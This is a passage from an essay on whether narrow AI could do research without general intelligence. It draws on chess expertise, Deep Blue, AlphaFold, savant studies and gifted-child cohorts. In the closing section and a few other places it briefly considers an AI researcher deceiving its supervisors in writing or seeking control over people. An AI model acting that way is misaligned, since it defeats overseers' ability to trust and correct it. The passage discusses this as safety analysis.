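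Masters' advantage on random positions is also small. Roughly 400 points on the Elo scale, which rates chess players' skill, separate a class A player from a master. A player rated 400 points higher recalls about one more piece from a random position and about five more from a real one. Gobet and Simon checked whether masters were just guessing more often, but masters put fewer pieces on wrong squares than weaker players did. Gobet and Simon thought that someone who knows a great many patterns will sometimes find one on a random board by luck. A computer simulation that had learned patterns from real games also did better on random boards the more patterns it knew. The correction therefore supports the original explanation of chess skill.

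On this account, most of a master's skill is knowledge of chess, acquired over about ten years of practice. The knowledge he relies on is therefore narrow, but this leaves open how much general ability he needed to acquire it.

### Intelligence and chess skill

Scientists may score highly on intelligence tests only because schools and universities select them partly by tests that correlate with intelligence. Chess players don't face this selection, since anyone can join a chess club. *Checking the "Academic Selection" argument* (Sala, Burgoyne and colleagues, 2017) tested this explanation by combining seven studies, with 485 participants, that compared chess players with non-players. The players scored about half a standard deviation higher on tests related to intelligence, which would put the average player above roughly 69% of non-players.

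Six of the seven studies compared groups with similar education, so schooling is unlikely to explain the whole gap. One study also matched its groups on general intelligence, which would tend to make the gap smaller. But the comparison cannot show that intelligence causes chess skill, because people who enjoy abstract problems may both do well on the tests and be more likely to take up chess.

Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues (2016), in *The Relationship between Cognitive Ability and Chess Skill*, asked instead whether better players score higher on cognitive tests than weaker ones. They combined 19 studies with 1,779 participants and found an average correlation of 0.24. Their 2018 correction lowered this to 0.22 after they found a mistake in how they had handled several results from the same people. The correlations with learned knowledge and mental speed were no longer statistically significant,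 but those with fluid intelligence and short-term memory still were.

A correlation of 0.22 allows many exceptions. A player whose skill is three standard deviations above the mean of the players in such a study will, on average, be only 0.66 standard deviations above their mean in cognitive ability. If scores are normally distributed, about a quarter of players with that level of skill will be below the group's mean in cognitive ability.

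The relationship also seems to weaken as players improve. In the 2016 analysis, fluid intelligence correlated with chess skill at 0.32 among young players and 0.11 among adults, and at 0.32 among unranked players and 0.14 among ranked ones. The psychologist K. Anders Ericsson had predicted something like this. He argued that experts acquire specialised mental mechanisms that gradually take over from general ability, so differences in general ability stop mattering.

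Burgoyne and colleagues advise caution about this. All the adults in their data were ranked and most of the young players were not, so it is hard to separate the effects of age and skill. The studies also measured skill differently in the two groups, using ratings for ranked players and a chess test for nearly all the unranked players.

Moreover, ranked players differ less from one another than chess players in general, and a narrow range of skill makes any correlation look weaker. Their ratings had an average standard deviation of 148 points, against 200 for the rating system as a whole. The usual correction for a restricted range is

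*r′* = *ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²),

where *r* is the observed correlation and *u* is the ratio of the wider spread to the narrower one, here 200/148. It raises 0.14 to about 0.19, which is still well below 0.32. The restricted range of ratings probably explains part of the difference but not all of it.

Even if Ericsson is right that intelligence makes almost no difference to results among strong adult players, chess may still need general intelligence. Correlations and *g* both measure only differences between people. The correlation between intelligence and results would be close to zero if chess needed no general intelligence, but also if it needed only as much as all the players had. Human data on chess therefore cannot settle the question, for the same reason that counting generally intelligent scientists cannot.

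### Whether learning chess helps with anything else

If playing chess made people better at unrelated things, it would be hard to train a narrow expert, human or machine. Psychologists call improvement from training in an unrelated field "far transfer." Many schools teach chess partly in the hope that it will help children with mathematics.

Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, combined the results of experiments that taught children chess. Across mathematics, literacy and tests of cognitive ability, children taught chess scored about a third of a standard deviation higher than those who were not. But in nearly all of these experiments, the comparison group received nothing new. Children may do better for a while after starting any exciting activity that their teachers expect to help. A fair test therefore gives the comparison group some other new activity, which researchers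 call an active control. Only one of the chess experiments did this, and the effect was 0.10 standard deviations.

One experiment is little to go on, but studies of other kinds of training show the same pattern. Music lessons produced a gain of 0.25 standard deviations over children who did nothing special, but only 0.03 over children with an active control. For working memory exercises, the gains were 0.18 and 0.05 in the same two comparisons. The exercises improved performance on other memory tasks by about 0.45 standard deviations, whichever comparison the researchers used. Training therefore carries over to tasks that closely resemble the one people practised and hardly at all to distant ones. Sala and Gobet explain this with an old theory that skills transfer to the extent that two tasks share elements. The tens of thousands of chess patterns a master knows don't help with algebra because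 they don't occur there.

The theory of shared elements also fits Yudkowsky's example of red and blue cars, but it does not show how much research has in common with the abilities that people would prefer an AI researcher to lack.

The experiments on children do not show either whether a machine that starts with nothing would build some general abilities while learning to play chess. Chess lessons add only the part of the skill that is special to chess, much as graduate school adds only the part that is special to mathematics. Somebody had to build such a machine to find out.

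### Hofstadter's expectation

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that no program that played only chess would be able to beat every human being. He thought a program that could do so would have general intelligence, and might decline a game because it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

This was a reasonable guess at the time. Hofstadter knew of de Groot's experiments and described them in the same book. Masters win by seeing what matters in a position, not by examining more moves than other people, and this kind of perception seemed to depend on a person's whole mind. Every master also had general intelligence.

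In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. It could not hold a conversation. Deep Blue examined many millions of positions a second, far more than any human can, and scored them with rules that its engineers had worked out with the help of strong players. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning, has said that people are bad at chess because they lack the speed and memory to search the tree of possible moves. Computers have both. LeCun also recalls that Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, predicted in the 1960s that a computer would be the best player in the world within ten years. A computer did eventually become the best player, but it took longer than Minsky expected.

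Hofstadter may well have been right about how people play, but he wrongly assumed that a machine would have to play the same way. Masters rely on perception because their brains are good at recognising patterns and bad at long searches, so their way of playing depends on the brain as well as the game. Nobody could see this from human players alone, because in 1979 there were no masters without general intelligence to compare them with.

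Deep Blue was goal-directed, since it chose each move for the outcome it expected. Yet it never tried to distract Kasparov or interfere with his clock, because it could consider only legal chess moves and its world model contained only a board and the pieces on it. A chess program needs to know only what the rules of chess describe, which doesn't include people. A program that planned laboratory experiments would need some representation of equipment and money, and probably of the people who control them.

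Deep Blue shows that a program can play chess with great skill without having general intelligence or goals outside chess. For other fields, it shows only that the argument from human experts can fail. Yudkowsky and Soares point out in the supplement to If Anyone Builds It that chatbots had to be general in ways that chess engines did not, because conversation touches on nearly everything people know. Someone who had watched only chess might have wrongly expected the first good conversationalist to be as narrow as Deep Blue.

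### Protein structures

Predicting protein structures is closer to the work of a scientist. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the chain's sequence cheaply, but finding its shape by experiment is much harder. They often grow crystals of the protein and pass X-rays through them, which can take months or years and sometimes fails. People train for a long time to do this work, and all of them have general intelligence. Hofstadter's reasoning would suggest that a machine needs it too.

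AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from its sequence. In 2020 its second version entered CASP, a contest in which entrants predict protein shapes that are not yet public and the organisers later compare the predictions with laboratory measurements. In a majority of cases AlphaFold's predictions were about as accurate as an experiment. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues (2026) treat the program as the archetype of a successful specialist and attribute its gains to a design and training process aimed at that one task.

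Like Deep Blue, AlphaFold did not need a wider understanding of the world, but it took over only part of the structural biologist's job. A biologist can often start from a predicted shape for an ordinary protein instead of growing a crystal. She still has to work out which protein is worth studying, whether to trust the prediction, and what the shape means for a disease. Proteins also move and attach to other molecules, so a single predicted shape may miss the change that interests her. When the prediction is doubtful, somebody has to determine the structure in the laboratory.

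AlphaFold also depended on the people whose work it partly replaced. It learned from a public archive of protein shapes that experimenters had measured over about half a century. Without those measurements, it would have had nothing to train on, and no one could have checked whether its predictions were right. The program is narrow, but many generally intelligent people contributed to it, including the engineers who decided that protein folding was a suitable problem.

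AlphaFold therefore shows that a machine without general intelligence can perform a difficult step in a research specialty better than the specialists could before. It does not show that such a machine can do the specialist's whole job, because people chose the question and decided in advance what would count as an answer. The result alone resembles research because producing it used to require a trained scientist.

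### Fixed objectives and checkable answers

Chess and protein folding were good targets for a narrow program because both have a fixed objective and answers that a machine can check. The aim of a chess game has not changed for centuries, and the aim of structure prediction is to put each atom where it really is. The rules of chess determine who has won, and a computer can measure the distance between an atom's predicted and measured positions.

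These features matter because engineers improve a program by comparing many attempts and keeping what works. If each comparison is quick and reliable, the program or its designers can go through millions of them without understanding anything beyond the score. Chess programs can even produce their own practice games by playing both sides. When the score is unreliable or takes years to arrive, something else has to guide the search. In human research this is usually judgement, which people draw from a broad picture of the subject and its surroundings.

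Many research problems lack the fixed objective and clear result of a chess game. The objective often changes during the work, as when an attempt to explain one result turns up a more interesting one. Experts may disagree for years about whether an explanation is correct. Bowkis and colleagues describe much of alignment research as fuzzy and hard to supervise, although the agents that Chen and colleagues built did have a numerical score to improve. Formal mathematics is closer to chess, since a computer can check a proof, but there is no such check on the choice of which theorem to prove.

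There is also a selection effect. Engineers build narrow programs for problems with clear scores, so most of their successes are on such problems. These successes show that general intelligence is often unnecessary where the score is clear. They provide little evidence about other problems, so we can't conclude from them that narrow programs can do most of what scientists do.

The remaining problems also limit what a narrow program is worth. Suppose that programs take over a share *q* of a researcher's work and do it instantly, while she does the rest at her old speed. Her work speeds up by a factor of

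1 / (1 − *q*).

If programs do 60% of a researcher's work in almost no time, she works 2.5 times as fast. If they do 90%, she works ten times as fast. Specialised programs could therefore be very valuable in a field with many well-defined steps, but they would have to do 99% of the research to make it a hundred times faster. The last few per cent are likely to be the parts without a clear score.

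Yudkowsky and Soares connect Deep Blue's narrowness with its small effect on the economy. They have found no narrow domain in which success would be enough to save the world, and they suspect this is no accident. They may be right that only broad systems can do work of that importance. Another possibility is that valuable work usually mixes tasks that have clear scores with tasks that don't, so a program that can do only the scored part is less useful than people hoped. If so, AlphaFold belongs somewhere between Deep Blue and ChatGPT, because it greatly changed one field in which a slow, difficult step happened to have a clear score.

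### Are humans general at all?

The comparison assumes that humans have general intelligence, which two prominent researchers publicly disagreed about in December 2025. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that LeCun said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist. He argued that people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, but human intelligence is highly specialised. We consider ourselves general, he said, only because we do not notice the problems we cannot solve. Chess was one of his examples, since machines play it so much better than we do.

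Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Universal intelligence would mean acting intelligently in every environment a computer could simulate, which nobody claims people can do. Hassabis's weaker claim rested on a comparison between minds and computers, which is also made by people who describe general intelligence as a threshold. He said a brain is an approximate Turing machine (a mathematical model of a computer), so its architecture could in principle learn anything computable with enough time and memory. He conceded that any finite system has to specialise somewhat in the problems it meets. But he found it remarkable that people had invented chess, science and the 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

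Goldfeder and colleagues set out LeCun's side at greater length in February 2026. Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player in history. They argue that he is good only by human standards and mediocre by any objective measure, since it is no longer especially difficult to write a program that plays far better. They add that some animals can echolocate, which people cannot do at a high level. They reply to Hassabis that even if the brain resembles a Turing machine, its memory, time and attention are limited, so it can handle only a tiny part of all possible problems.

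Much of this disagreement is about a word. Both sides accept that people can learn an impressive variety of things and that machines beat them at chess. Hassabis is describing what a brain could learn with unlimited time and resources, while Goldfeder and colleagues are describing what it can learn in a lifetime.

Carlsen is also a weak example of human narrowness. His chess shows that human skill at the game has a limit, and that the limit is low compared with what a computer can reach, but it doesn't show how many other fields a person could learn. Someone might be mediocre by objective standards at a thousand different things, and we would still call her general. Echolocation is a better example, because people do not seem to get very far at it even with practice.

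Their case for specialised AI rests partly on the "no free lunch" theorem from the mathematics of optimisation. Roughly, the theorem is that all search methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. A method can therefore be better than its rivals only by suiting some problems more than others. But the average includes a vast number of problems with no pattern, which nobody wants to solve. The problems people care about come from one world and have much in common. We can't tell from the theorem whether a system that suits all of them would be much worse at each than a set of specialists.

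Goldfeder and colleagues make a more practical argument from limited resources. A system that has to fold both proteins and laundry will probably fold proteins less well than one that concentrates on proteins. Training on several tasks can make a model worse when the tasks compete for the same capacity, although they accept that it can help when the tasks share an underlying structure. Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether that exception covers science and the pursuit of power.

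LeCun's argument that people are specialists offers no human example of the narrow alignment researcher some people hope for, which would be much more limited than a human being. If he is right, Einstein was a specialist, and great science does not need true generality. But human abilities include planning, language, deception and guessing what other people want, and a machine that was narrow only in the way humans are could do all of these.

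The system that Goldfeder and colleagues recommend is not narrow either. Their goal is an AI that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and at useful tasks we cannot do. At a given moment such a system might know only about proteins, but its capacity to adapt would be extremely broad. They also suggest combining separate specialists into larger systems, with engineers designing how the parts coordinate. Each part could then be truly narrow, but the combination may be able to carry out a plan that no part could carry out alone.

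If Hassabis is right, human specialists are even less useful as a model for narrow AI, because all of them are narrow only in knowledge. He describes the large general-purpose models behind current AI systems the same way, so an alignment researcher built on one, like Chen and colleagues' agents, would be narrow only in its assignment. Developers who wanted an AI with narrow capacity would have to build something more like AlphaFold, and nobody knows how to do that for work without a clear score.

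LeCun also claims that intelligence does not by itself make a system want to dominate. Deep Blue is consistent with this but is poor evidence for it, since a program that knows only a chessboard could not want to dominate anything else. Better evidence would be a system that understood power and people and still had no interest in controlling them.

Goldfeder and colleagues propose measuring intelligence by how quickly a system acquires new skills. The same measurement would help show whether an AI researcher is narrow in capacity. Developers could take a system that does good research in one field, train it in another, and compare how much training it needs with how much an untrained system needs to reach the same level. If the first system learns much faster, it has acquired something general along with its specialty. If it needs just as much training, most of what it learned before was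 probably specific to its original field, like a chess master's patterns.

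## Savants and mathematically gifted children

Savants are better evidence than chess players of what happens to a skill when general ability is low. They are people with a serious mental disability or a developmental condition, often autism, who do one thing remarkably well. Psychologists have tested a few of them closely enough to learn how the skill works and what its limits are.

### How common savants are

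Treffert (2009), in *The savant syndrome*, estimates that as many as one in ten autistic people has some remarkable ability. Savant syndrome also occurs with other developmental disabilities and after injury to the nervous system. About half of all savants are autistic, according to *Exploring the familial role of social responsiveness differences between savant and non-savant children with autism*, and their skills usually lie in music, art, calendar calculation, mathematics, or mechanical and spatial work.

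Estimates of how many people are savants are rough. Heavey (1997), in a thesis on calendar calculators, compares two surveys from the 1970s. Rimland sent questionnaires to the parents of 5,400 autistic children and judged 531 of the children, or 9.8%, to be savants. Hill wrote to 300 residential institutions in the United States. The 111 that replied cared for about 90,000 people with mental disabilities and reported 54 savants, or 0.06%. Autism probably explains much of the difference. But neither researcher tested anyone's skill, so parents may have exaggerated, and the institutions that did not reply may also have had savants.

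Most savants would not impress anyone who didn't know about their disability. Treffert calls them "talented" and reserves "prodigious" for those whose skill would be outstanding in a person of average intelligence. Heavey reports Treffert's late-1980s estimate that fewer than 100 documented cases were prodigious.

The savant label does not guarantee low general ability. According to *Savant syndrome has a distinct psychological profile in autism*, a savant's talent must exceed the person's own overall level of functioning, which may be average or better. A savant's test scores therefore matter more here than the label.

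### Calendar calculators

Savant calendar calculators can name the weekday of a date such as 1 April 1850 in 1.5 to 10 seconds, according to Pring's *Memory characteristics in individuals with savant skills*. Some can do this for dates spanning thousands of years.

The calendar has many regularities that savants can exploit. An ordinary year lasts 52 weeks and one day, so a date moves forward by one weekday each year, or by two when a 29 February comes in between. Over 28 years it moves 28 days for the years and seven more for the leap days, which makes exactly five weeks, so 18 July 1988 and 18 July 2016 were both Mondays. The rule fails across a year such as 1900, which was not a leap year, but the whole calendar repeats every 400 years. April and July always begin on the same weekday because they start 91 days, or 13 weeks, apart. Someone who has absorbed a few rules like these needs to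 remember only a few dates.

Savants who can name the weekday of a date seem to use regularities in the calendar, since they answer more quickly when the date falls in a year with a familiar layout. Pring, Heavey and Hermelin compared a group of these savants with people of the same age, ability and diagnosis who had no special skill. The savants were no better at repeating digits or recalling lists of words, but they remembered dates much better, even when they did not have to work out the weekday.

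Pring and a colleague then told eight savants to remember lists of eight dates without calculating anything. They recalled 5.9 dates on average when all the dates in a list fell on the same weekday and 3.9 when the weekdays differed. The savants evidently group dates by weekday in memory, much as chess masters group pieces.

Calendar calculators often have low IQs, though not always extremely low ones. Heavey mentions an 18-year-old who scored 81 on both the verbal and non-verbal parts of an intelligence test, lower than about 90% of people. He began calculating dates after surgeons removed the left hemisphere of his brain when he was eight.

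A calendar calculator may be able to subtract years but not plain numbers. Yamaguchi (2009), in *Savant syndrome and prime numbers*, describes a case that Howe and Smith published in 1988. They asked a calendar calculator, a boy with an intellectual disability, to subtract 1963 from 1981, and he guessed 9,000 and then 3. When they asked how old someone born in 1963 would be in 1981, he usually answered correctly, and he could even manage 2302 minus 1841 in this form.

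Pring's explanation is that someone like this can learn such a structured skill through implicit learning, in which people pick up regularities from examples without being able to state the rules. She writes that deliberate learning varies a lot between individuals, but implicit learning varies little with age or intelligence. The calendar suits this kind of learning because a new example arrives every day. Some people with very high general ability have the skill too, including the mathematicians A. C. Aitken and John Conway. *Effective Connectivity Reveals Strategy Differences in an Expert Calculator* suggests that other people rarely acquire it because they are not interested enough.

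Calendar calculation is a fairly good example of a rule-based skill that does not need high general ability. But the rules are few and never change, so someone who has mastered them has nothing more to discover about the calendar.

### A man who recognised prime numbers

Skill with numbers looks closer to research. In *Factors and primes*, Hermelin and O'Connor (1990) asked an autistic young man, called Michael in later papers, and a normal control to factor numbers, recognise primes and produce new ones. The two made a similar number of errors and used similar strategies, but worked at markedly different speeds.

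Michael had no speech and made almost no use of written words. The blog post *Verbatim* (2006) reprints the passage in which Hermelin and O'Connor explain how they learned of his skill. His parents knew that he could factorise, so the researchers included some primes, which he had never been asked to identify, in a list of numbers for him to factorise. When he reached the primes, his mother said, "he looked at me as if I were mad." Both parents had degrees in mathematics, so he may have met the idea of primes earlier without anyone noticing, though he could not have discussed it with them.

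Pring reports that Michael took about 11 seconds to identify a prime of four or five digits and about 50 seconds to generate one. *A specific calculating ability* (Anderson, O'Connor and Hermelin, 1998) tried to find out whether he was remembering a long list of primes or calculating, by looking at how long he took over different numbers.

The standard way to test whether a number is prime is to divide it by each prime up to its square root. If none divides it exactly, the number is prime. To test 989, whose square root is about 31, you would try 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19 without success and then find that 23 goes in 43 times. You can reject 987 almost at once, because it divides by 3. A prime such as 991 takes longest, because you have to try every prime up to 31. Somebody who remembered the primes would have no reason to spend more time on 989 than on 987.

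Anderson and colleagues timed mathematics students as they divided by different primes, and used these times to predict how long the whole procedure would take for each number. They also predicted the times for a simple memory method. The division procedure fitted both the students' and Michael's answers well, but the memory method did not. The researchers concluded that Michael was calculating with a complex procedure.

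Yamaguchi thinks the feat is less impressive than it sounds. The largest number in that experiment was 993, so a complete test needs only division by the 11 primes up to 31. The last digit shows whether a number is divisible by 2 or 5, which leaves nine divisions. He adds that Michael's results in the 1990 study are consistent with dividing only by 2, 3 and 5.

In 1985, Oliver Sacks wrote that autistic twins who could barely do arithmetic exchanged six-digit primes for pleasure, and later much longer ones. He said he had checked their answers in a book of primes of up to ten digits, but Yamaguchi pointed out that there are too many such primes to fit in a book. When Yamaguchi asked, Sacks no longer had the book and thought it might have stopped at eight digits. Yamaguchi is inclined to accept the claim about six-digit primes and to doubt the rest.

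The twins may not have needed a complete test even for the six-digit primes. Confirming a prime just under a million takes more than 150 divisions, but most non-prime numbers have a small factor. Dividing only by the 25 primes below 100 would classify about 96% of six-digit numbers correctly, although more than a third of those that passed would not be prime. Unless Sacks checked many answers carefully, the twins could have seemed to understand numbers much more deeply than they did.

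Michael's calculation rests on rules, but he is a poor example of skill without general ability. Anderson and colleagues call him a savant with a low IQ. Yet Pring reports that he scored the equivalent of an IQ of 128 on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of completing visual patterns that is often used to measure fluid intelligence. About 3% of people score that high. He could not be scored on a vocabulary test. An overall IQ score that depends partly on language would hide how well he could reason, so his case is better evidence that a person can calculate and solve problems without language.

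### Christopher and his languages

Christopher, born in England in 1962, cannot look after himself and has lived since 1988 in a community for people with developmental disabilities. He can also read, write, speak and translate more than twenty languages, with varying fluency. The linguists Neil Smith and Ianthi Tsimpli studied him for many years and published a book about him, *The Mind of a Savant*, in 1995. Smith, Tsimpli and colleagues, in *The Signs of a Savant*, list his test scores, on scales where the average is 100:

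| Test | Christopher's score |
|---|---|
| Raven's matrices | 75 at age 14, 76 at age 32 |
| Wechsler scale, non-verbal part | 42 at age 13, 52 at age 27 |
| Wechsler scale, verbal part | 89 at age 13, 98 at age 27 |
| Drawing a man | 40 at age 14, 63 at age 32 |
| Vocabulary, age 28 | English 121, German 114, French 110, Spanish 89 |

His difficulties go well beyond drawing. He struggles to do up a button and cannot play noughts and crosses. He passed one type of test of whether he understands that someone else holds a false belief, but failed another.

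Smith and Tsimpli (1991), in *Linguistic modularity*, gave the language savant Christopher passages in 16 languages to translate aloud without preparation. He began at once and translated nearly word by word, at about the speed of someone reading English aloud. His translations from French, German, Spanish and Greek were reasonably good. In other languages he sometimes produced nonsense and did not seem to mind. He translated a Turkish sentence about people broadening their knowledge on holiday as saying that the people were scientists. When they asked him to read a passage through and think about its meaning first, he sat rigid, obviously distressed, and said he couldn't.

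Memory accounts for part of his skill, since he knows a huge number of words, but some of his mistakes show that he also applies rules. Many abstract nouns in Portuguese have the same ending, and he invented a word by adding that ending to the stem for "examination". The correct word is shorter and irregular. Someone who only remembered words would not make up a plausible one. Smith and Tsimpli also found that he could judge whether sentences in other languages were grammatical, which they took as strong evidence that vocabulary alone could not explain his skill.

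Languages he had never seen provided a better test. Smith, Tsimpli and Ouhalla (1993), in *Learning the impossible*, taught him Berber, a North African language, and recorded everything he saw of it. Within minutes he worked out how to change a verb for a masculine subject, from only two relevant examples. Pring and Hermelin note that he acquired its vocabulary and word forms significantly faster than normal controls. He found sentence structure harder. Nearly all the Berber sentences he saw began with the verb, but he put the verb first in only one of the first 20 sentences he translated into Berber and otherwise kept to English order. Smith and colleagues suggested that he might speak many languages but have only one grammar.

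They also invented a language, Epun, with rules that they believed no human language could have, including one for emphasis that depended on counting words. If Christopher had a specialised ability for language and little else, he should struggle with these rules, while four people of normal intelligence should be able to work them out by general reasoning. The results only partly supported this prediction, because the normal learners' performance was itself complicated. Developers could still use the same design to test whether an AI researcher relies on a specialised ability, by including some problems that no ability specific to its field would solve.

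The psychologist Elizabeth Bates doubted that Christopher was a savant in the usual sense. In *On Language Savants and the Structure of the Mind* (1997), she asked whether he might instead have normal language and severely impaired visual and spatial skills. His verbal scores support this interpretation, as does a test in which he read 35 short dialogues and had to draw the implied conclusion. In one, a woman refuses coffee by saying that it would keep her awake. He made almost no errors, so his general reasoning seems intact when problems are presented in words.

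Smith and Tsimpli concluded from Christopher's case that language has no "cognitive prerequisites", meaning general mental abilities that a person needs before learning it. Bates pointed out that children learn most of their grammar between 18 months and three years of age, so grammar cannot require more general ability than a toddler has. Christopher performed at the level of a child of about five or above even on his worst tests. To prove their claim, Smith and Tsimpli would have had to find someone who learned grammar with less general ability than a toddler has.

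Bates's argument is harder to apply to research, because toddlers don't do research. Language could require very little general ability while research requires much more than Christopher has. She also noted that practice can produce surprising skill without any special ability. A student with an IQ of about 100 learned to repeat nearly 80 random digits after about 230 hours of training in memory techniques. Christopher has been obsessed with languages since he was six or seven, which has given him far more practice than that.

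### Whether a savant has done research

Nobody appears to have documented a savant with clearly low general ability who produced original research. Michael's apparent recognition of primes without instruction comes closest. Yamaguchi observes that if a savant really discovered the concept of primes without a book or a teacher, it would be an important scientific fact. But it would be a rediscovery, and Michael's score on the matrices test makes it doubtful that his general ability was low.

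Savants can be original in other ways. Pring argues that their knowledge is flexible enough for creative work, and some musical savants can imitate particular styles. But the evidence so far includes no case of a savant finding a new question and settling it. The calendar, primes and vocabulary supply questions with known answers, as chess and protein folding do.

The absence of savant researchers is some evidence that research needs general ability. Suppose, with an invented number, that if general ability were unnecessary, 1 savant in 100 would do original research. The probability of finding no researcher among 100 savants would then be

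0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

If research does require general ability, the probability of finding none is 1. By Bayes' rule, someone who began with a 50% belief that it is necessary should move to

1 / (1 + 0.37) ≈ 0.73,

or about 73%.

The result depends mostly on the invented rate at which savants would do research. If that rate were 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100, the probability of finding no savant researchers would rise to about 0.90, and the 50% belief would move only to about 53%. One in 100 seems generous, since only a small minority of people without disabilities ever do original research. The figure of 100 savants is also generous, because Treffert counted fewer than 100 prodigious savants, and many of them were musicians or artists. If 20 had a skill that might be useful in research, a rate of 1 in 100 would move the belief to about 55%.

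Savants have also had little opportunity to do research. Many grew up in institutions, and few would have had a university education. Somebody who cannot speak or write, like Michael, would have trouble explaining a discovery. The researchers who tested him gave him problems whose answers they knew, so their tests, though sensible for studying calculation, were a poor way to find out whether he could do research.

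Yamaguchi considers whether Sacks's twins might have used a more advanced test for primes, and remarks that if they could understand it, their diagnosis of impairment would have been wrong. The same could be said of any savant who published a theorem. If doctors and psychologists withdrew the diagnosis from everyone who did research, they would never find a savant researcher, even if research did not require general ability.

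For these reasons, the number of savant researchers is only weak evidence about narrow AI researchers. The individual cases are more informative because they show which parts of a task a savant finds hard. The boy who could subtract years could not subtract the same numbers out of context, and Christopher could not pause while translating to consider what a passage meant. Research often requires both abilities, since a scientist has to apply a method to unfamiliar problems and notice when a result makes no sense. Still, a program's human supervisors could do some of this for it.

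According to Pring, Trehub and Schellenberg argue that savants show no sign of setting explicit goals, evaluating their progress or seeking feedback, all of which contribute to high ability in other people. If they are right, people can acquire an intricate skill without much deliberate planning. But savants do pursue their interests persistently, and Hermelin and O'Connor found them more obsessional than other autistic people. So savants may be motivated, but only within narrow interests.

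### Children with lopsided gifts

Mathematically gifted children provide the opposite kind of evidence, because their general ability is high and many of them have gone on to do research. The psychologist Julian Stanley founded the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth at Johns Hopkins University in 1971. He and his successors gave the SAT, the American university entrance test, to children of about 12 or 13. Pupils usually take it at 16 or older, so it can separate very able children who would all score near the top of an ordinary school test.

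In *Contrasting Intellectual Patterns Predict Creativity in the Arts and Sciences* (2007), Gregory Park, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow used the study to ask how early abilities relate to later achievement. They followed 2,409 people who had scored in the top 1% for their age by age 13, and more than 25 years later looked at who had earned patents, published novels or won university posts. They added each child's mathematical and verbal scores to get the level, and subtracted the verbal score from the mathematical score to get the tilt.

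People's overall scores predicted how much they had achieved, and the balance between their mathematical and verbal scores predicted the field. Those whose scores leaned towards mathematics were more likely to obtain patents or academic posts in science and engineering, while those who leaned towards the verbal side were more likely to publish novels or obtain posts in the humanities.

Level and tilt measure quite different things. Suppose that both tests depend equally on *g*, so that a child's mathematical score is *λg* + *e*ₘ and her verbal score is *λg* + *e*ᵥ. Then

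level = 2*λg* + *e*ₘ + *e*ᵥ

tilt = *e*ₘ − *e*ᵥ.

The general factor cancels out of the tilt. If *g* accounts for 40% of the variance in each test, it accounts for about 57% of the variance in the level across the whole population. The share would be smaller in a sample chosen for high scores, because its members differ less in *g*. The results are therefore consistent with general ability affecting how much people achieve and more specific abilities influencing which field they enter.

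Interests would produce a similar pattern. A child who loves mathematics will probably practise it more, score better on the test and become an engineer. The tilt at 13 may partly reflect her existing interests.

In *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* (2008), Park, Lubinski and Benbow grouped 1,586 people from the top 1% by whether their highest degree was a bachelor's, a master's or a doctorate. Within each group, those who had scored higher on the mathematics test by age 13 were more likely to have at least one patent or scientific publication.

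Early ability continued to matter among people who had already completed a doctorate, whereas in chess the link between intelligence and skill seems to be weaker among stronger players. But the 2008 study used only the mathematics score, which reflects special ability in mathematics as well as *g*, so it can't show that general ability helps a scientist more than special ability does.

The top 1% also covers a wide range of ability. On an IQ scale with a standard deviation of 15, it begins at about 135, and one person in 10,000 scores above about 156. The study could therefore find large differences in achievement between people who were all unusually able.

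More importantly for narrow AI researchers, nobody in the gifted cohort had low ability in their weaker subject. A hypothetical girl might score three standard deviations above the average for her age in mathematics and only 1.5 above it in verbal ability. This is a strong tilt, but she would still have better verbal ability than about 93% of children her age, and with some effort she could probably become a competent lawyer. The cohort therefore cannot tell us whether someone could still do research without their other abilities.

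### Researchers who read other minds poorly

Autistic people with high general ability show a sharper contrast between research skill and one particular ability. Simon Baron-Cohen and colleagues (1999) described three of them in *A Mathematician, a Physicist and a Computer Scientist with Asperger Syndrome*. Asperger syndrome was then the usual diagnosis for autistic people whose language had developed without delay. The mathematician was a professor who had won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. The other two were university students.

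Baron-Cohen and colleagues gave them a test of judging what a person is thinking or feeling from photographs of the area around the eyes. All three did worse than expected. They had no such difficulty with questions about how physical things work or with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that requires planning a sequence of moves. The researchers concluded that understanding other minds is separate from general intelligence, planning and reasoning about the physical world.

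The study is small, and only the mathematician had done research at the highest level. His case alone is still enough to refute the claim that great mathematics requires a normal ability to read faces. It is also evidence against the strongest form of Yudkowsky's idea that people prove theorems with the reasoning they apply to other people.

This case is weaker evidence against a more careful form of the claim. The mathematician had a deficit compared with other adults, but he still understood a fair amount about people. He had colleagues, taught students and knew enough about what other mathematicians found convincing to persuade them of his results. The test also measures only a quick judgement from a photograph. Working out over several days what a rival believes and how to mislead him is a different task, and someone with a high IQ might do it by explicit reasoning even if they find faces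 hard to read.

The distinction between reading faces and understanding motives matters for an AI researcher because it would probably deal with people in writing. A system that could not interpret facial expressions might still learn a great deal about human motives from text, and it could deceive its supervisors without seeing their faces. The mathematician's case would be reassuring only if someone showed that his difficulty extended to predicting and influencing what people do, which the test with photographs does not measure.

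## How mathematicians' brains handle mathematics

Brain scans offer some evidence about which abilities mathematicians use when they do mathematics. A test with photographs can't show this, though it can show that a mathematician reads faces poorly. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen, which changes where the brain is working harder. Yudkowsky claimed that people prove theorems with the reasoning they apply to handaxes and to one another. If he is right, we might expect mathematics to use many of the same parts of the brain as making tools and dealing with people. Brain injuries also offer useful evidence, because some patients lose one ability and keep another.

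### Mathematicians in a scanner

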